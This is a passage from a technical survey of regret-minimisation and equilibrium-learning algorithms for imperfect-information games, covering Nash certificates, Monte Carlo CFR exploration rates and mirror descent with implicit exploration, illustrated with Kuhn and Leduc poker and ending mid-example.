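ε_t ≤ V_upper(μ⁺, ν⁻) − V_lower(μ⁺, ν⁻).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the very policies that the program plays next. As long as ε_t is large, the next game is likely to pass through something uncertain. Each visit to a chance node reduces its margin, and the total over T games leads to the main result for rewards between 0 and 1:

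E[smallest ε_t so far] ≤ 2C√(2M/T) + N/T.

N is the number of nodes found, and M is the largest value of k ln 2 + ln(4T²C) at any chance node found.

This theorem guarantees that the gap is at most ε_t with high probability, because the bounds after game t are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t². It guarantees the rate at which ε_t shrinks only in expectation. Markov's inequality turns that rate into a bound that fails with probability at most δ, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ.

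Kuhn poker has a single chance node, the deal, with k = 6. Once the program has explored the whole tree, the upper and lower games differ only by the margin at the deal, so ε_t is exactly 2ρ on the 0-to-1 scale. This gap is 0.19 after 1,000 hands and 0.01 after about 630,000. The theorem guarantees 0.01 only after about 2.8 million hands.

### Certificates

The number ε_t is an upper bound on the learner's exploitability gap that the learner can compute while learning, which a bandit learner otherwise lacks. The idea comes from *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020), where the program could query any node of the tree directly. The paper defines a certificate as an explored part of the game together with a pair of policies whose gap is at most ε for any values of the unexplored payoffs within their ranges. Checking a certificate takes time proportional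 to the size of the explored part.

A certificate can leave out any position that arises only if both players deviate from their policies, because a best response changes only one player's policy. For example, in the Kuhn poker equilibrium where the first player never opens with a bet, the second player always calls a bet with a king. Folding a king to an opening bet would require both players to deviate, so its payoff doesn't affect the gap. Six of the 30 endings can be left out for this reason, so an exact certificate needs only the other 24 payoffs.

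Certificates cover a smaller share of the tree in larger games. Given the exact chance probabilities, the program found an exact equilibrium of Leduc poker with 13 card ranks after exploring 337,312 nodes. The rules allowed unlimited raises, which makes the tree infinite, but the search never went past 12 raises in a row. The certificate covered 9.4% of the tree cut off at 12 raises, compared with 13.3% for the game with five ranks.

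However, small certificates don't always exist. In one counterexample, two players repeatedly play matching pennies, where each picks a side of a coin and one wins if the sides match. Only the second player learns the other's earlier choices. If the tree has N endings, every certificate for a gap of ε has at least about N^(1−O(ε)) nodes, which is nearly the whole tree when ε is small. Even when a small certificate exists, the time to find it can grow exponentially with its size, because the program may explore the relevant branch last.

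Unknown chance probabilities limit how fast an algorithm can converge. In the black-box setting, Zhang and Sandholm prove that an algorithm whose certificates fail with probability at most an inverse power of t cannot achieve a rate better than order √(log t / t). The proof uses a single choice between a sure reward of 1/2 and a coin flip with a slightly different average reward. Their method matches this rate. In experiments on Leduc poker (166,366 nodes) and the bidding card game Goofspiel (54,421 nodes), it produced informative certificates in fewer games than the tree had nodes.

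Solving two games exactly after every hand is slow, so the paper also gives a cheaper version that makes one CFR update per game, using the upper bound on each player's own reward. A complication is that the margin at a rarely visited node grows with t until the next visit, so the certificate for the average policies can jump back up. The proof therefore works with a related bound that adds up each round's uncertainty as it stood at the time. Up to a term of order 1/√T, that bound is

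(R + U)/T,

where R is CFR's regret and U is the cumulative uncertainty about chance and unexplored branches.

### Two readings of one theorem

Kozuno and colleagues list this method's rate as (X√A + Y√B)/√T with high probability, while Bai and colleagues list it as needing S²AB/ε² games to reach a gap of ε. Only the second bound depends on S, the number of hidden states.

The rate that Kozuno and colleagues give is the usual bound on R/T for CFR. It leaves out U, which the theorem bounds by 2C√(2TM) + N in expectation. Their rate is right if the program already knows the chance probabilities and T is large, because only the N term of U's bound then remains, but otherwise U can dominate.

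Bai and colleagues' figure accounts for learning the chance probabilities. Solving 2C√(2M/T) = ε gives T = 8C²M/ε², and substituting S for C and AB for M gives S²AB/ε², up to a constant factor. In the original theorem, however, C is the number of chance nodes, and M depends on the number of chance outcomes, not the number of player actions. C is 1 in a card game with a single deal, but it can approach SAB, which is larger than S, if chance moves after every combination of state and actions.

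The table compares the three formulas for Kuhn poker with 3 and with 52 cards. S is the number of states where a player acts, which is 24 with 3 cards and 10,608 with 52. The first two rows omit logarithms and powers of H. The third is calculated at ε = 0.01 and includes all constants, but omits the small N/T term.

| Source of the bound | Games for a gap of ε | 3 cards | 52 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
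| Kozuno and colleagues | (X√A + Y√B)²/ε² | 288/ε² | 87,000/ε² |
| Bai and colleagues | S²AB/ε² | 2,300/ε² | 450,000,000/ε² |
| Original theorem | 8C²M/ε² | 280/ε² | 15,000/ε² |

Even the square of C is probably an artefact of the proof, which in effect allows a visit to every chance node in every game. One game passes through at most D chance nodes, so T games make at most DT visits in total. With this limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replaces C with √(CD), the same form as in the bound for CFR-PSRL. Zhang and Sandholm note, for the special case of a one-player bandit, that a more detailed analysis would improve the dependence on the number of arms.

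### When the number of hidden states matters

A model describes every hidden state, but a player only needs to know how well its actions perform at its own information sets. In 52-card Kuhn poker, the model includes a probability for each of the 2,652 possible deals, whereas a player has only 104 information sets. The best later model-free algorithms need on the order of (XA + YB)/ε² games, with no dependence on S. With n cards, this number grows in proportion to n, while the model-based bound above grows with n².

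The difference is greatest when a player cannot distinguish many of the hidden states and chance moves often, with separate unknown probabilities each time. It disappears in games of perfect information, where every state is its own information set. It also shrinks if the program is given some information about the chance moves. For example, if it is given that the shared card in Leduc poker comes from the same deck whatever the players bet, it can pool its counts across betting sequences. If it is also given the contents of the deck, it has no chance probabilities to estimate. The bounds being compared are all upper bounds, so they do not prove that a model-based method must play more games.

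### Recent work

For some matrix games, posterior sampling has guarantees that hold for each fixed game, not just on average over a prior. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study the simplest version. Each round, one learner draws a payoff matrix from the posterior, plays an equilibrium of it for both sides and updates the single entry it observes. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the gaps of the policies played over T rounds add up to O(√T) in expectation, or O(log T) if the equilibrium is pure, meaning that neither player randomises. The constants in these bounds depend on the game. Dividing the bounds by T bounds the expected gap of the average policies. The T^(-1/4) limit on current policies doesn't apply, because this learner sees both actions and sets both policies.

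Playing an equilibrium of a wrong model may not generate the data needed to correct it. Zhou and colleagues met this problem, and it is also the main difficulty in the proof by Abe and colleagues. Abe and colleagues show that the probability of sampling a model close enough to the truth on the relevant entries stays above a fixed positive level, however few observations there are. The learner therefore keeps playing the true equilibrium's actions, without forced exploration after observing every entry once at the start. They also cite a 2021 result that Thompson sampling can have linear regret against an opponent who avoids revealing the payoffs.

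For longer games, *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bounds regret under posterior sampling when both players see the state. This regret compares the rewards earned with the value of the game, so bounding it does not bound exploitability. For example, two players who always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors earn exactly the value of the game, but an opponent who chose paper would beat either of them every time. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses confidence sets in games that need not be zero-sum, and its bound again contains S². *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (2023) studies partial observation with function approximation, where a parametric model replaces the table of states.

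Other researchers learn a compressed model with neural networks. To test this approach, *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) solves an abstract version of a game with CFR+ and measures the resulting policy's exploitability in the original game. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, an abstraction size of 5 was enough to model the game perfectly, even though as many as 625 information sets can share the same public information. Computing exploitability this way requires the original game, so the learner can't use it to certify its policy.

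## Why did learning by sampled counterfactual regret first reach only T^(-1/4)?

A player can run counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) without a model of the game by estimating CFR's updates from the games it plays. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, gave the first algorithm of this kind with a high-probability regret bound on a game tree unknown to the player in advance. Its regret is at most of order T^(3/4), so in self-play the gap of the average policies is at most of order T^(-1/4). The exponent comes from exploration, because the algorithm has to play seemingly bad actions in some games to keep its estimates from being too noisy.

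### A separate regret at each information set

CFR runs a small learning algorithm at every information set, which chooses only among the actions available there. This local algorithm needs a loss for each action that takes the rest of the game into account. The counterfactual loss of action a at information set x in step h is

L^t_h(x, a) = ℓ^t_h(x, a) + Σ μ^t_{h+1:h′}(x′, a′) · ℓ^t_{h′}(x′, a′).

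The sum runs over all later information sets x′ that can follow x and a, and over the actions a′ there. The factor μ^t_{h+1:h′} is the product of the player's own action probabilities after step h. L therefore measures the result of taking a and then following the current policy. It includes the probability that chance and the opponent lead to x, but not the probability that the player's own actions do. L is called "counterfactual" because it weights x as if the player had done everything it could to reach it.

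The immediate regret at x compares the local policy with the best single action:

R(x) = max over a of Σ_t [Σ_a′ μ^t_h(a′|x) · L^t_h(x, a′) − L^t_h(x, a)].

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR and proved that the player's total regret is at most the sum of these local regrets, with negative ones counted as zero. To see why, change the policy from μ^t to a competitor μ′ at one information set after another and add up the effects:

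Σ_t ⟨μ^t − μ′, ℓ^t⟩ = Σ_x μ′_{1:h−1}(x) · Σ_t Σ_a [μ^t_h(a|x) − μ′_h(a|x)] · L^t_h(x, a).

The weight μ′_{1:h−1}(x) is the competitor's probability of playing towards x, so it lies between 0 and 1. The rest of each term is at most R(x).

Suppose again that both Kuhn poker players choose actions uniformly at random, and that the first player holds a king. The table gives values in antes. Each regret is the action's value minus the current policy's value, multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the information set.

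| Information set | Probability from chance and opponent | Value of each action | Value of current policy | Regret per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King at the start | 1/3 | bet 3/2, pass 3/4 | 9/8 | bet 1/8, pass −1/8 |
| King facing a bet | 1/6 | call 2, fold −1 | 1/2 | call 1/4, fold −1/4 |

Always betting would gain 1/8 per hand. Always passing and then calling would lose 1/8 at the first decision and gain 1/4 at the second, for the same net gain of 1/8. The positive local regrets sum to 3/8, three times the true regret for this card, because no single policy can collect both gains.

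Zinkevich and colleagues' local algorithm is regret matching. It adds up each action's regret and plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals, or uniformly if no total is positive. After one exact update in the example, the player always bets and always calls with a king. Regret matching keeps each R(x) below Δ√(AT), where Δ is the range of the payoffs, so the total regret is at most ΔX√(AT). *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) replaces X in this bound with a smaller number, which is found by grouping the information sets by the player's own earlier actions and adding up the square roots of the group sizes. In Kuhn poker this gives 2√3 ≈ 3.5 for the first player and √6 ≈ 2.4 for the second, instead of 6 for each.

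### Updating from a single game

Computing L exactly takes a full pass over the tree and requires the opponent's policy. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues avoided part of this work by drawing the cards at random in each iteration. One iteration visited 18,496 of the 1.65 × 10^12 states in their simplified version of Texas hold'em. Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea to a family of methods called Monte Carlo CFR, which can sample any part of the tree and use importance sampling to keep the estimated regrets correct on average.

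One member of the family, external sampling, draws the moves of chance and the opponent at random but tries all of the player's own actions. It needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR. A bandit learner can't use it, because the learner would have to return to the same situation and try something else. Outcome sampling needs only one ordinary game per update:

1. Play a game with a sampling policy w against the opponent's current policy. Let u be the reward and w(z) the product of the player's own sampling probabilities along the path to the ending z.
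2. Compute u/w(z).
3. Work backwards through the player's information sets on that path. At each x, multiply u/w(z) by the probabilities that the current policy μ^t gives to the player's later actions in the game. Call the result v, and let a be the action taken at x.
4. Add v · (1 − μ^t(a|x)) to the total regret for a, and subtract v · μ^t(a|x) from the total for every other action at x.
5. Apply regret matching at the information sets on the path.

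The opponent's and chance's probabilities cancel, as they did in the importance-sampled losses earlier. The sampling policy w may differ from μ^t, as long as it plays every path with positive probability.

Suppose the first player again has a king, and w and μ^t are both uniform. The player passes, faces a bet, calls and wins 2. The path has probability 1/4 under w, so u/w(z) is 8. The regret for calling rises by 4 and the regret for folding falls by 4. At the first decision v is 4, so the regret for passing rises by 2 and the regret for betting falls by 2. The exact changes at that decision are −1/8 for passing and 1/8 for betting, so this update has the wrong sign and is sixteen times too large. The hand comes up only once in 24, and over many hands the errors cancel. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) also describes outcome sampling as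 needing less computation than external sampling but having high variance.

### The least likely path

How fast the errors cancel depends on the path that w is least likely to play. Let η be the smallest product w(z) over all paths. In *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm split the question in two. They allow any algorithm with low regret and any unbiased estimate of the losses, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

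true regret ≤ regret on the estimated losses + (Δ + Δ/η) · √(2T ln(1/δ)).

The last term comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the sum of T random errors if each has mean zero and a bounded size. One estimate can be as large as Δ/η, so the sum can reach about Δ√T/η. The inequality applies to one competitor policy at a time. Extending the bound to all deterministic policies at once adds X ln A to the logarithm, because there are at most A^X of them, and leaves the dependence on T unchanged.

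The regret on the estimated losses also grows with 1/η, because regret matching's bound is proportional to the range of its losses, and importance sampling increases that range from Δ to Δ/η. Both parts of the regret are therefore of order √T/η.

Lanctot and colleagues had already proved a bound with the factor 1/η. Their bound grows with √(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, whereas the newer one grows with √(ln(1/δ)). If δ is one in a million, the first factor is 1,000 and the second is about 3.7.

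A simple way to keep η above zero is to choose a random action with probability ε at each decision and follow the current policy otherwise. Each action then has probability at least ε/A, and a path with d of the player's own decisions has probability at least (ε/A)^d. This bound is tiny in long games, because the worst path requires a random choice at every decision. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) and *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) both point out this exponential dependence on game length.

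Deciding once per game whether to explore helps a lot. The table compares the two rules when each decision has two actions and the exploration probability is 0.1. In the last column, the player chooses every action uniformly at random in one game out of ten.

| Player's decisions in a game | η if it explores at single decisions | η if it explores for whole games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/400 | 1/40 |
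| 5 | 1/3,200,000 | 1/320 |
| 10 | 1/10^13 | 1/10,240 |

The number of games needed to reach a given gap grows as 1/η², so with ten decisions the first rule's guarantee is useless in practice.

### Exploring a tree that is still unknown

Lanctot and colleagues suggested that a player could use outcome sampling against a real opponent by following its current policy with some exploration. They expected that, with the number of games known in advance, one could bound the regret by balancing the regret from exploring against the regret from a small η, but they did not carry out the analysis. Farina and Sandholm took up the suggestion and found two obstacles to the hoped-for regret of order √T. Exploring at individual decisions makes η exponentially small, and the existing theorem did not account for the reward lost while exploring.

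They first defined a learning model for the problem, the interactive bandit. Before each game, an adversary secretly chooses the payoff at every ending and the signal the player would receive at every observation point. The adversary may base these choices on the player's past actions. The player then sees only the signals on its own path and the payoff at the end. Special cases of this adversary include chance combined with a learning opponent, and an opponent who changes the rules from one game to the next.

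The model gives the player less feedback than the full-feedback model, where the player sees the entire loss vector after each game, and more than bandit linear optimisation, where it sees only its total loss. Algorithms for bandit linear optimisation could in principle handle the game too, but Farina and Sandholm knew of none that worked without the full tree in advance. Their own algorithm starts without the tree. When a game first reaches an information set, the algorithm learns which actions are legal there and creates a local learning algorithm for it. This delay does not hurt performance, because the estimated losses at an information set are zero in every game that misses it. If the adversary never sends the signals that lead to some part of the tree, the algorithm never discovers that part, but no competing policy could have earned anything there either.

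Before game t the algorithm tosses a biased coin. With probability 1 − β_t it plays the whole game with its current policy μ^t, and with probability β_t it plays the whole game with an exploring policy ξ. In sequence form, the sampling policy is

w^t = (1 − β_t) · μ^t + β_t · ξ.

The algorithm uses the outcome-sampling update, which divides by η, the probability of the path under the whole mixture w^t, regardless of the result of the coin flip. If η_0 is the smallest probability that ξ gives to any path, then η is at least β_t · η_0.

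In their theory, the best exploring policy ξ picks each action with probability proportional to the number of endings that can follow it. In Kuhn poker, two endings can follow the first player's bet, since the opponent folds or calls. Three can follow a pass, since the opponent either passes too or bets, and after a bet the first player folds or calls. The exploring policy therefore passes with probability 3/5, and its least likely path has probability 3/10, compared with 1/4 for uniform play. The difference is much larger in a lopsided tree, such as one where a player can stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Uniform play reaches each of the last step's two endings with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million, while the exploring policy reaches each of the 21 endings with probability 1/21.

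In general, this policy gives every path a probability of at least 1/(XA), as Farina, Kroer and Sandholm showed, and makes the constant in the regret bound polynomial in the size of the tree. But counting the endings requires knowing the tree, which the player has yet to discover. Farina and Sandholm allow any positive weights in place of the counts, with uniform play as a fallback. The regret is still of order T^(3/4), but the constant grows with 1/η_0, which is about a million in the stopping game. Kozuno and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both list the algorithm with a polynomial constant, but that holds only if the player knows the counts or the tree is well balanced.

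### Where T^(3/4) comes from

For a fixed exploring policy, the regret bound has three parts:

R_max ≤ R_est + (Δ/β_T) · (1 + 1/η_0) · √(2T ln(2/δ)) + Δ · Σ_t β_t.

R_est, CFR's regret on the estimated losses, is of order √T/β_T. The middle term is mainly the difference between estimated and true losses, but it also includes the randomness in the player's sampled actions, which adds only about √T. The last term is the loss from exploring, since playing ξ instead of μ^t loses at most Δ per game.

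If the exploration probability β is the same in every game, the regret is about √T/β + βT, ignoring constants. More exploration improves the estimates but reduces the reward. The table shows this trade-off for T = 10^8.

| Share of games spent exploring, β | Cost of estimation, √T/β | Cost of exploration, βT | Total per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10^6 | 10^6 | 0.02 |
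| 0.001 | 10^7 | 10^5 | 0.1 |

The two terms are equal when β² = T^(-1/2), so β = T^(-1/4). Each term is then T^(3/4), and dividing by T gives T^(-1/4). Since η is β times a constant that depends on the game, this is the same as balancing an estimation term of √T/η against an exploration term proportional to ηT.

Farina and Sandholm let the exploration probability fall as β_t = min(1, k · t^(-1/4)) for some constant k, so that the player needn't know T in advance. The exploration probabilities then add up to at most (4/3)k · T^(3/4). Their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret against every fixed policy is at most

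c · Δ · T^(3/4) · √(ln(2/δ)),

where c depends on the game and on k but not on T or δ.

The regret of the policies the algorithm actually plays can grow as fast as the T^(3/4) upper bound. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker explores uniformly against an opponent who always uses the equilibrium policy. The player earns −1/6 of an ante on average in each exploring hand, compared with −1/18 under an equilibrium policy, and so loses an extra 1/9 of an ante each time. No policy earns more than −1/18 against this opponent, so the other hands can't make up for the loss. With k = 1, the expected regret is at least about 0.15 · T^(3/4), or roughly 150,000 antes after 10^8 hands. Exploring less often would reduce this loss, but the term √T/β in the bound would then grow faster than T^(3/4).

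This calculation applies to one algorithm and gives no lower bound for others. It is also unrelated to the T^(-1/4) limit on the convergence of current policies.

### Exploring without paying for it in self-play

Farina and Sandholm designed their algorithm for an opponent the player doesn't control. The opponent may change its policy after every game, so the player can't explore for a while and then return to the same situation with a better policy. Losses in the games used for exploration also count toward the player's regret.

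In self-play the rewards lost while exploring don't matter in themselves, and Farina and Sandholm average only the current policies μ^t, without the exploring policy. But the loss from exploration still enters the proof, because the opponent explores at the same time. The max-player estimates how μ^t performs against the min-player's mixture of current and exploring policy, and the min-player likewise estimates how ν^t performs against the max-player's mixture. The two regrets therefore refer to different pairs of policies, so the values V(μ^t, ν^t) don't cancel when one adds the regrets. The remainder can be of order β_t per game, which again adds up to T^(3/4).

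A program that controls both players can let them explore in turn. Each round consists of two games:

1. The max-player uses its sampling policy w, while the min-player uses its current policy ν^t. Only the max-player's estimates come from this game.
2. The min-player uses its sampling policy, while the max-player uses μ^t. Only the min-player's estimates come from this game.

The program updates both policies after the second game. Both regrets now refer to μ^t and ν^t, and neither includes a loss from exploration, so the program can explore in every round. With a fixed η, the sum of the regrets is of order √T/η and the gap of the average policies is of order T^(-1/2)/η. Playing two games per round only changes the constant. In the table above, this scheme corresponds to deleting the third column and setting β = 1.

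*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) samples in this way, with neural networks instead of tables. One player mixes uniform choices into its policy while the other plays its current policy, and the regrets are estimated for the policies without the added exploration. Because the exploring player mixes at each decision, η still shrinks exponentially with the length of the game. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm avoid this by always sampling with the policy based on counts of endings. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, estimation then adds at most 2(XA + YB + 2) · Δ · √(2 ln(1/δ)/T) to the gap.

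Later papers disagree about how much these results had established. Kozuno and colleagues credit self-play Monte Carlo CFR with a rate of (X√A + Y√B)/√T with high probability. Their description requires an exploring policy that reaches everything with at least a constant probability, which removes the factor 1/η from the rate. That factor is a small constant in Kuhn poker with any number of cards, because each player makes at most two decisions. In a game with many decisions it can be as large as XA, even for the policy based on counts. Bai and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that Farina, Kroer and Sandholm did not bound the regret on the estimated losses, and they know of no complete version of the method with a polynomial number of games of order 1/ε². The 2009 theorem covers regret matching and gives T^(-1/2) whenever every ending has some minimum probability, so the dependence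 on T was not really in doubt. The results still lacked a good dependence on the size of the game, which Bai and colleagues' Balanced CFR later supplied by a similar separation of sampling from evaluation.

Alternating exploration does not help a player who faces an adversary. Farina and Sandholm left open whether any algorithm for that case could have regret below T^(3/4) with high probability when the player does not know the tree. They note that regret of order √T was already possible in expectation if the player knew the tree. Kozuno and colleagues answered the question in the same year with an algorithm that has regret of order √T with high probability and without knowledge of the tree. It uses implicit exploration instead of playing some games with an exploring policy.

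## How did mirror descent reach T^(-1/2) with high probability?

Online mirror descent (OMD) updates the whole policy at once, whereas CFR runs a separate learning algorithm at every information set. After each game, OMD moves to a policy that has low estimated loss but is close to the previous one. Farina, Schmucker and Sandholm (2021), in *Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games*, used OMD to obtain regret of order √T in expectation. In the same year, Kozuno and colleagues obtained the same order with high probability by adding a small constant to the divisor in the loss estimates.

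### Staying close to the previous policy

Let ℓ̃^t be an estimate of the losses in game t. OMD computes the next policy as

μ^{t+1} = argmin over μ of η⟨μ, ℓ̃^t⟩ + D(μ‖μ^t).

Here η is the step size, which controls how strongly the player reacts to a single game, and D measures the distance between policies. For a single decision, D is usually the relative entropy Σ_a μ(a) ln(μ(a)/μ^t(a)). With this choice, the update multiplies each action's probability by e^{−ηℓ̃(a)} and rescales the results to sum to 1.

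For a tree of decisions, both algorithms use a form of the dilated entropy distance, which Hoda and colleagues introduced for extensive-form games in 2010. In its simplest version it is

D(μ‖μ′) = Σ μ_{1:h}(x, a) · ln( μ_h(a|x) / μ′_h(a|x) ),

where the sum runs over all steps, information sets and actions. In other words, it adds up the relative entropies at the separate information sets, weighting each by the probability that the player's own actions under μ lead there. Take the first player in Kuhn poker with a king, starting from uniform play. The policy "always bet" is at distance ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The policy "always pass, then call" is at distance 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, because it also changes the second decision. What the always-betting player would do when facing a bet doesn't affect the distance, since that player never gets there.

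Because of this weighting, a program can solve the minimisation exactly by working backwards from the last decisions to the first. Every policy is within X ln A of the uniform policy.

### Regret of order √T in expectation

Farina and colleagues assume less feedback than the POMG model provides. After each game, the player learns only its total loss, not which information sets it passed through. Their algorithm repeats four steps.

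1. Take the current policy μ^t from OMD.
2. Draw a deterministic policy y^t by choosing one action at every information set with the probabilities in μ^t.
3. Play y^t and observe the total loss l = ⟨y^t, ℓ^t⟩.
4. Build an estimate of the whole vector ℓ^t from l, and pass it to OMD.

The estimate in step 4 uses y^t written as a vector of zeros and ones in sequence form. If C is the average of the matrix y^t(y^t)ᵀ, then the average of l·y^t is Cℓ^t, so multiplying l·y^t by an inverse of C gives ℓ^t on average. With a single decision, C is a diagonal matrix of the action probabilities, and the method reduces to importance sampling. In a larger tree, C may have no ordinary inverse because sequence-form policies satisfy linear constraints, so Farina and colleagues use a generalised inverse. The resulting estimate is correct on average for the difference in loss between any two policies, and regret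 depends only on these differences. They choose the inverse so that a program can compute the estimate in one pass over the player's tree, without writing down the matrix.

Single entries of this estimate can still be arbitrarily large. The analysis gets around this by measuring the estimate in a norm that changes with the current policy and gives little weight to entries for unlikely actions. In that norm, the average squared size is at most 4n³, where n is the number of pairs of an information set and an action. For every fixed policy μ′ this leads to

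E[R(μ′)] ≤ φ(μ′)/η + 4ηn³√(3d) · T,

where R(μ′) is the regret against μ′, d is the depth of the player's tree and φ(μ′) is a weighted dilated distance from uniform play to μ′. With η = 1/(2n^{3/2}√T), the bound becomes 2(φ(μ′) + √(3d)) · n^{3/2} · √T.

Each update takes two passes over the player's tree. The only earlier algorithm with polynomial-time updates and a similar guarantee, published by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin in 2008, needs a matrix decomposition whose running time grows with the cube of n. Farina and colleagues compared the two algorithms in four games: a small matrix game, Kuhn poker, Goofspiel and Leduc poker. The opponent played a fixed equilibrium policy. Their algorithm had lower regret in all four, and in Goofspiel and Leduc poker each update of the older algorithm took about a thousand times as long. They also ran an online form of outcome sampling, which had the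 advantage of seeing the path of play. Outcome sampling did worse than their algorithm in the two small games and better in the two large ones.

### The best policy depends on the run

The bound above holds for each policy μ′ chosen before play starts, so it limits max E[R(μ′)]. The expected exploitability gap depends instead on E[max R(μ′)], which can be much larger.

A player's regret against each fixed policy can be about zero on average even when its regret against the best one is large. For example, a player in matching pennies wins when the sides match, and always chooses heads or tails with probability 1/2. From the second game on, the opponent keeps showing the side the player chose in the first. The player wins about half of these games. "Always heads" would have won them all in half of all runs and lost them all in the other half, so the player's regret against it is about zero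 on average. The same is true of "always tails". But in every run one of these two policies would have won all of these games, so the regret against the better one is always about T/2.

If the opponent fixes all its policies in advance, the best reply is the same in every run and the two quantities agree. In self-play, the opponent learns from the random results of earlier games, so the best reply can vary between runs. Farina and colleagues warn that when their algorithm plays itself, the players' average regrets might therefore not converge to zero. Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) also stress in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* that the two kinds of regret can differ greatly against an adaptive opponent.

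A high-probability bound avoids the problem if it covers all policies at once. In 2021, the known methods for getting such a bound from the total loss alone had serious drawbacks. Farina and colleagues list some that take exponential time per update, one with regret of order T^(2/3), and one with regret of order n^{9.5}√T whose updates become slower as T grows.

### Two size factors for one theorem

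Later papers nevertheless list the algorithm of Farina and colleagues among methods for finding equilibria, and they give different accounts of how its convergence rate depends on the size of the game. Kozuno and colleagues give its expected gap as (XA + YB)/√T. Bai and colleagues write that it needs (X⁴A³ + Y⁴B³)/ε² games to reach a gap of ε. For X = 1,000 and A = 10, the max-player's share is 10^8/ε² games under the first bound and 10^15/ε² under the second.

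The smaller figure doesn't follow from the theorem. Since n can be as large as XA, the factor n^{3/2} alone can reach (XA)^{3/2}. Bai and colleagues explain in a footnote that they got their figure by taking φ to be of order X and changing the step size to η = 1/√(X²A³T). Both terms of the bound are then of order X²A^{3/2}√T, and setting the resulting gap equal to ε gives X⁴A³/ε² games. The original step size would give X^{5/2}A^{3/2}√T, worse by a factor of √X.

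Even the larger figure can be too low for a lopsided tree, because the weight φ gives a decision at least doubles with every further decision that can follow. The last decision on a path has weight 2, the one before it at least 6, and the one before that at least 14. If a player can stop or continue at each of 20 steps, the first decision has a weight of about two million, although X is only 20. Farina and colleagues describe the range of φ as usually polynomial in the size of the tree, which allows for such exceptions. Neither figure is a proven rate for self-play, since the theorem covers only policies fixed in advance.

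### Implicit exploration

Kozuno and colleagues assume that the player sees its own path and the reward at each step, so they can estimate losses by importance sampling. They change the estimate by adding a constant γ > 0 to the divisor:

ℓ̃^t_h(x, a) = (1 − r^t_h) / (μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) + γ) if game t passed through x and a, and 0 otherwise.

No estimate can now exceed 1/γ, but the average estimate is too low because it equals the true loss multiplied by μ^t_{1:h}/(μ^t_{1:h} + γ). The table uses γ = 0.01 in the earlier Kuhn poker example, where the first player passes with a king and then folds to a bet. The true entry in the loss vector is 1/8 = 0.125.

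| Probability of passing, then folding | Plain estimate when it happens | With γ | Mean with γ | Standard deviation, plain | Standard deviation with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.120 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1/100 | 75 | 37.5 | 0.063 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1/10,000 | 7,500 | 74.3 | 0.001 | 30.6 | 0.3 |

The constant hardly changes the estimates for paths that the player often takes. For rare paths, it removes most of the noise but also most of the mean. Rarely played actions therefore look better than they are, and the algorithm reduces their probabilities more slowly. This is why the method is called implicit exploration (IX). *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore". Unlike explicit exploration, IX changes only the loss estimates, not the probabilities with which the player acts.

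For a single repeated decision, earlier algorithms with high-probability bounds had to choose uniformly at random in at least about √T of the T rounds, and many researchers conjectured that such bounds required this. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, proved that IX achieves them without it. *The Harder Path* (2026), a study of matrix games, presents IX as a simple remedy for the unbounded variance of plain importance sampling, which in theory prevents even the average policies from converging, but notes that IX's bias may slow convergence.

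### One update of IXOMD

Kozuno and colleagues call their algorithm implicit exploration online mirror descent (IXOMD). It starts from the uniform policy and uses the unweighted dilated entropy distance given above. In each game t, it performs four steps.

1. Play the game with μ^t, and record the information set x_h, action a_h and reward r_h at each step.
2. Compute the estimate ℓ̃_h for each step of the path.
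3. Set Z_{H+1} = 1. Then, from the last step to the first, compute Z_h = 1 − μ_h(a_h|x_h) + μ_h(a_h|x_h) · e^{−ηℓ̃_h} · Z_{h+1}.
4. At each visited information set, multiply the probability of the chosen action by e^{−ηℓ̃_h} · Z_{h+1}/Z_h and the probabilities of all other actions by 1/Z_h.

After T games, the algorithm returns the sequence-form average of its policies.

These steps solve the OMD minimisation exactly. At the last visited information set, the player faces a single decision, so the solution is the exponential rule, and the minimum of the objective there is −ln Z_H. One step earlier, choosing a_{H−1} therefore adds ηℓ̃_{H−1} to the objective for the immediate loss and −ln Z_H for everything after it. This is again a single decision with a known value for each action, so the same argument applies at each step back to the start of the game. Later losses thus affect earlier decisions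 through Z_h. At information sets outside the path, all loss estimates are zero, so the minimiser leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose a game has two decisions with two actions each, and the current policy is uniform. The player loses 0 at the first decision and 1 at the second. Let γ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. The chosen path has probability 0.5 after the first decision and 0.25 after the second, so the estimates are

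ℓ̃_1 = 0/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0 and ℓ̃_2 = 1/(0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 3.333.

The backward pass starts from Z_3 = 1:

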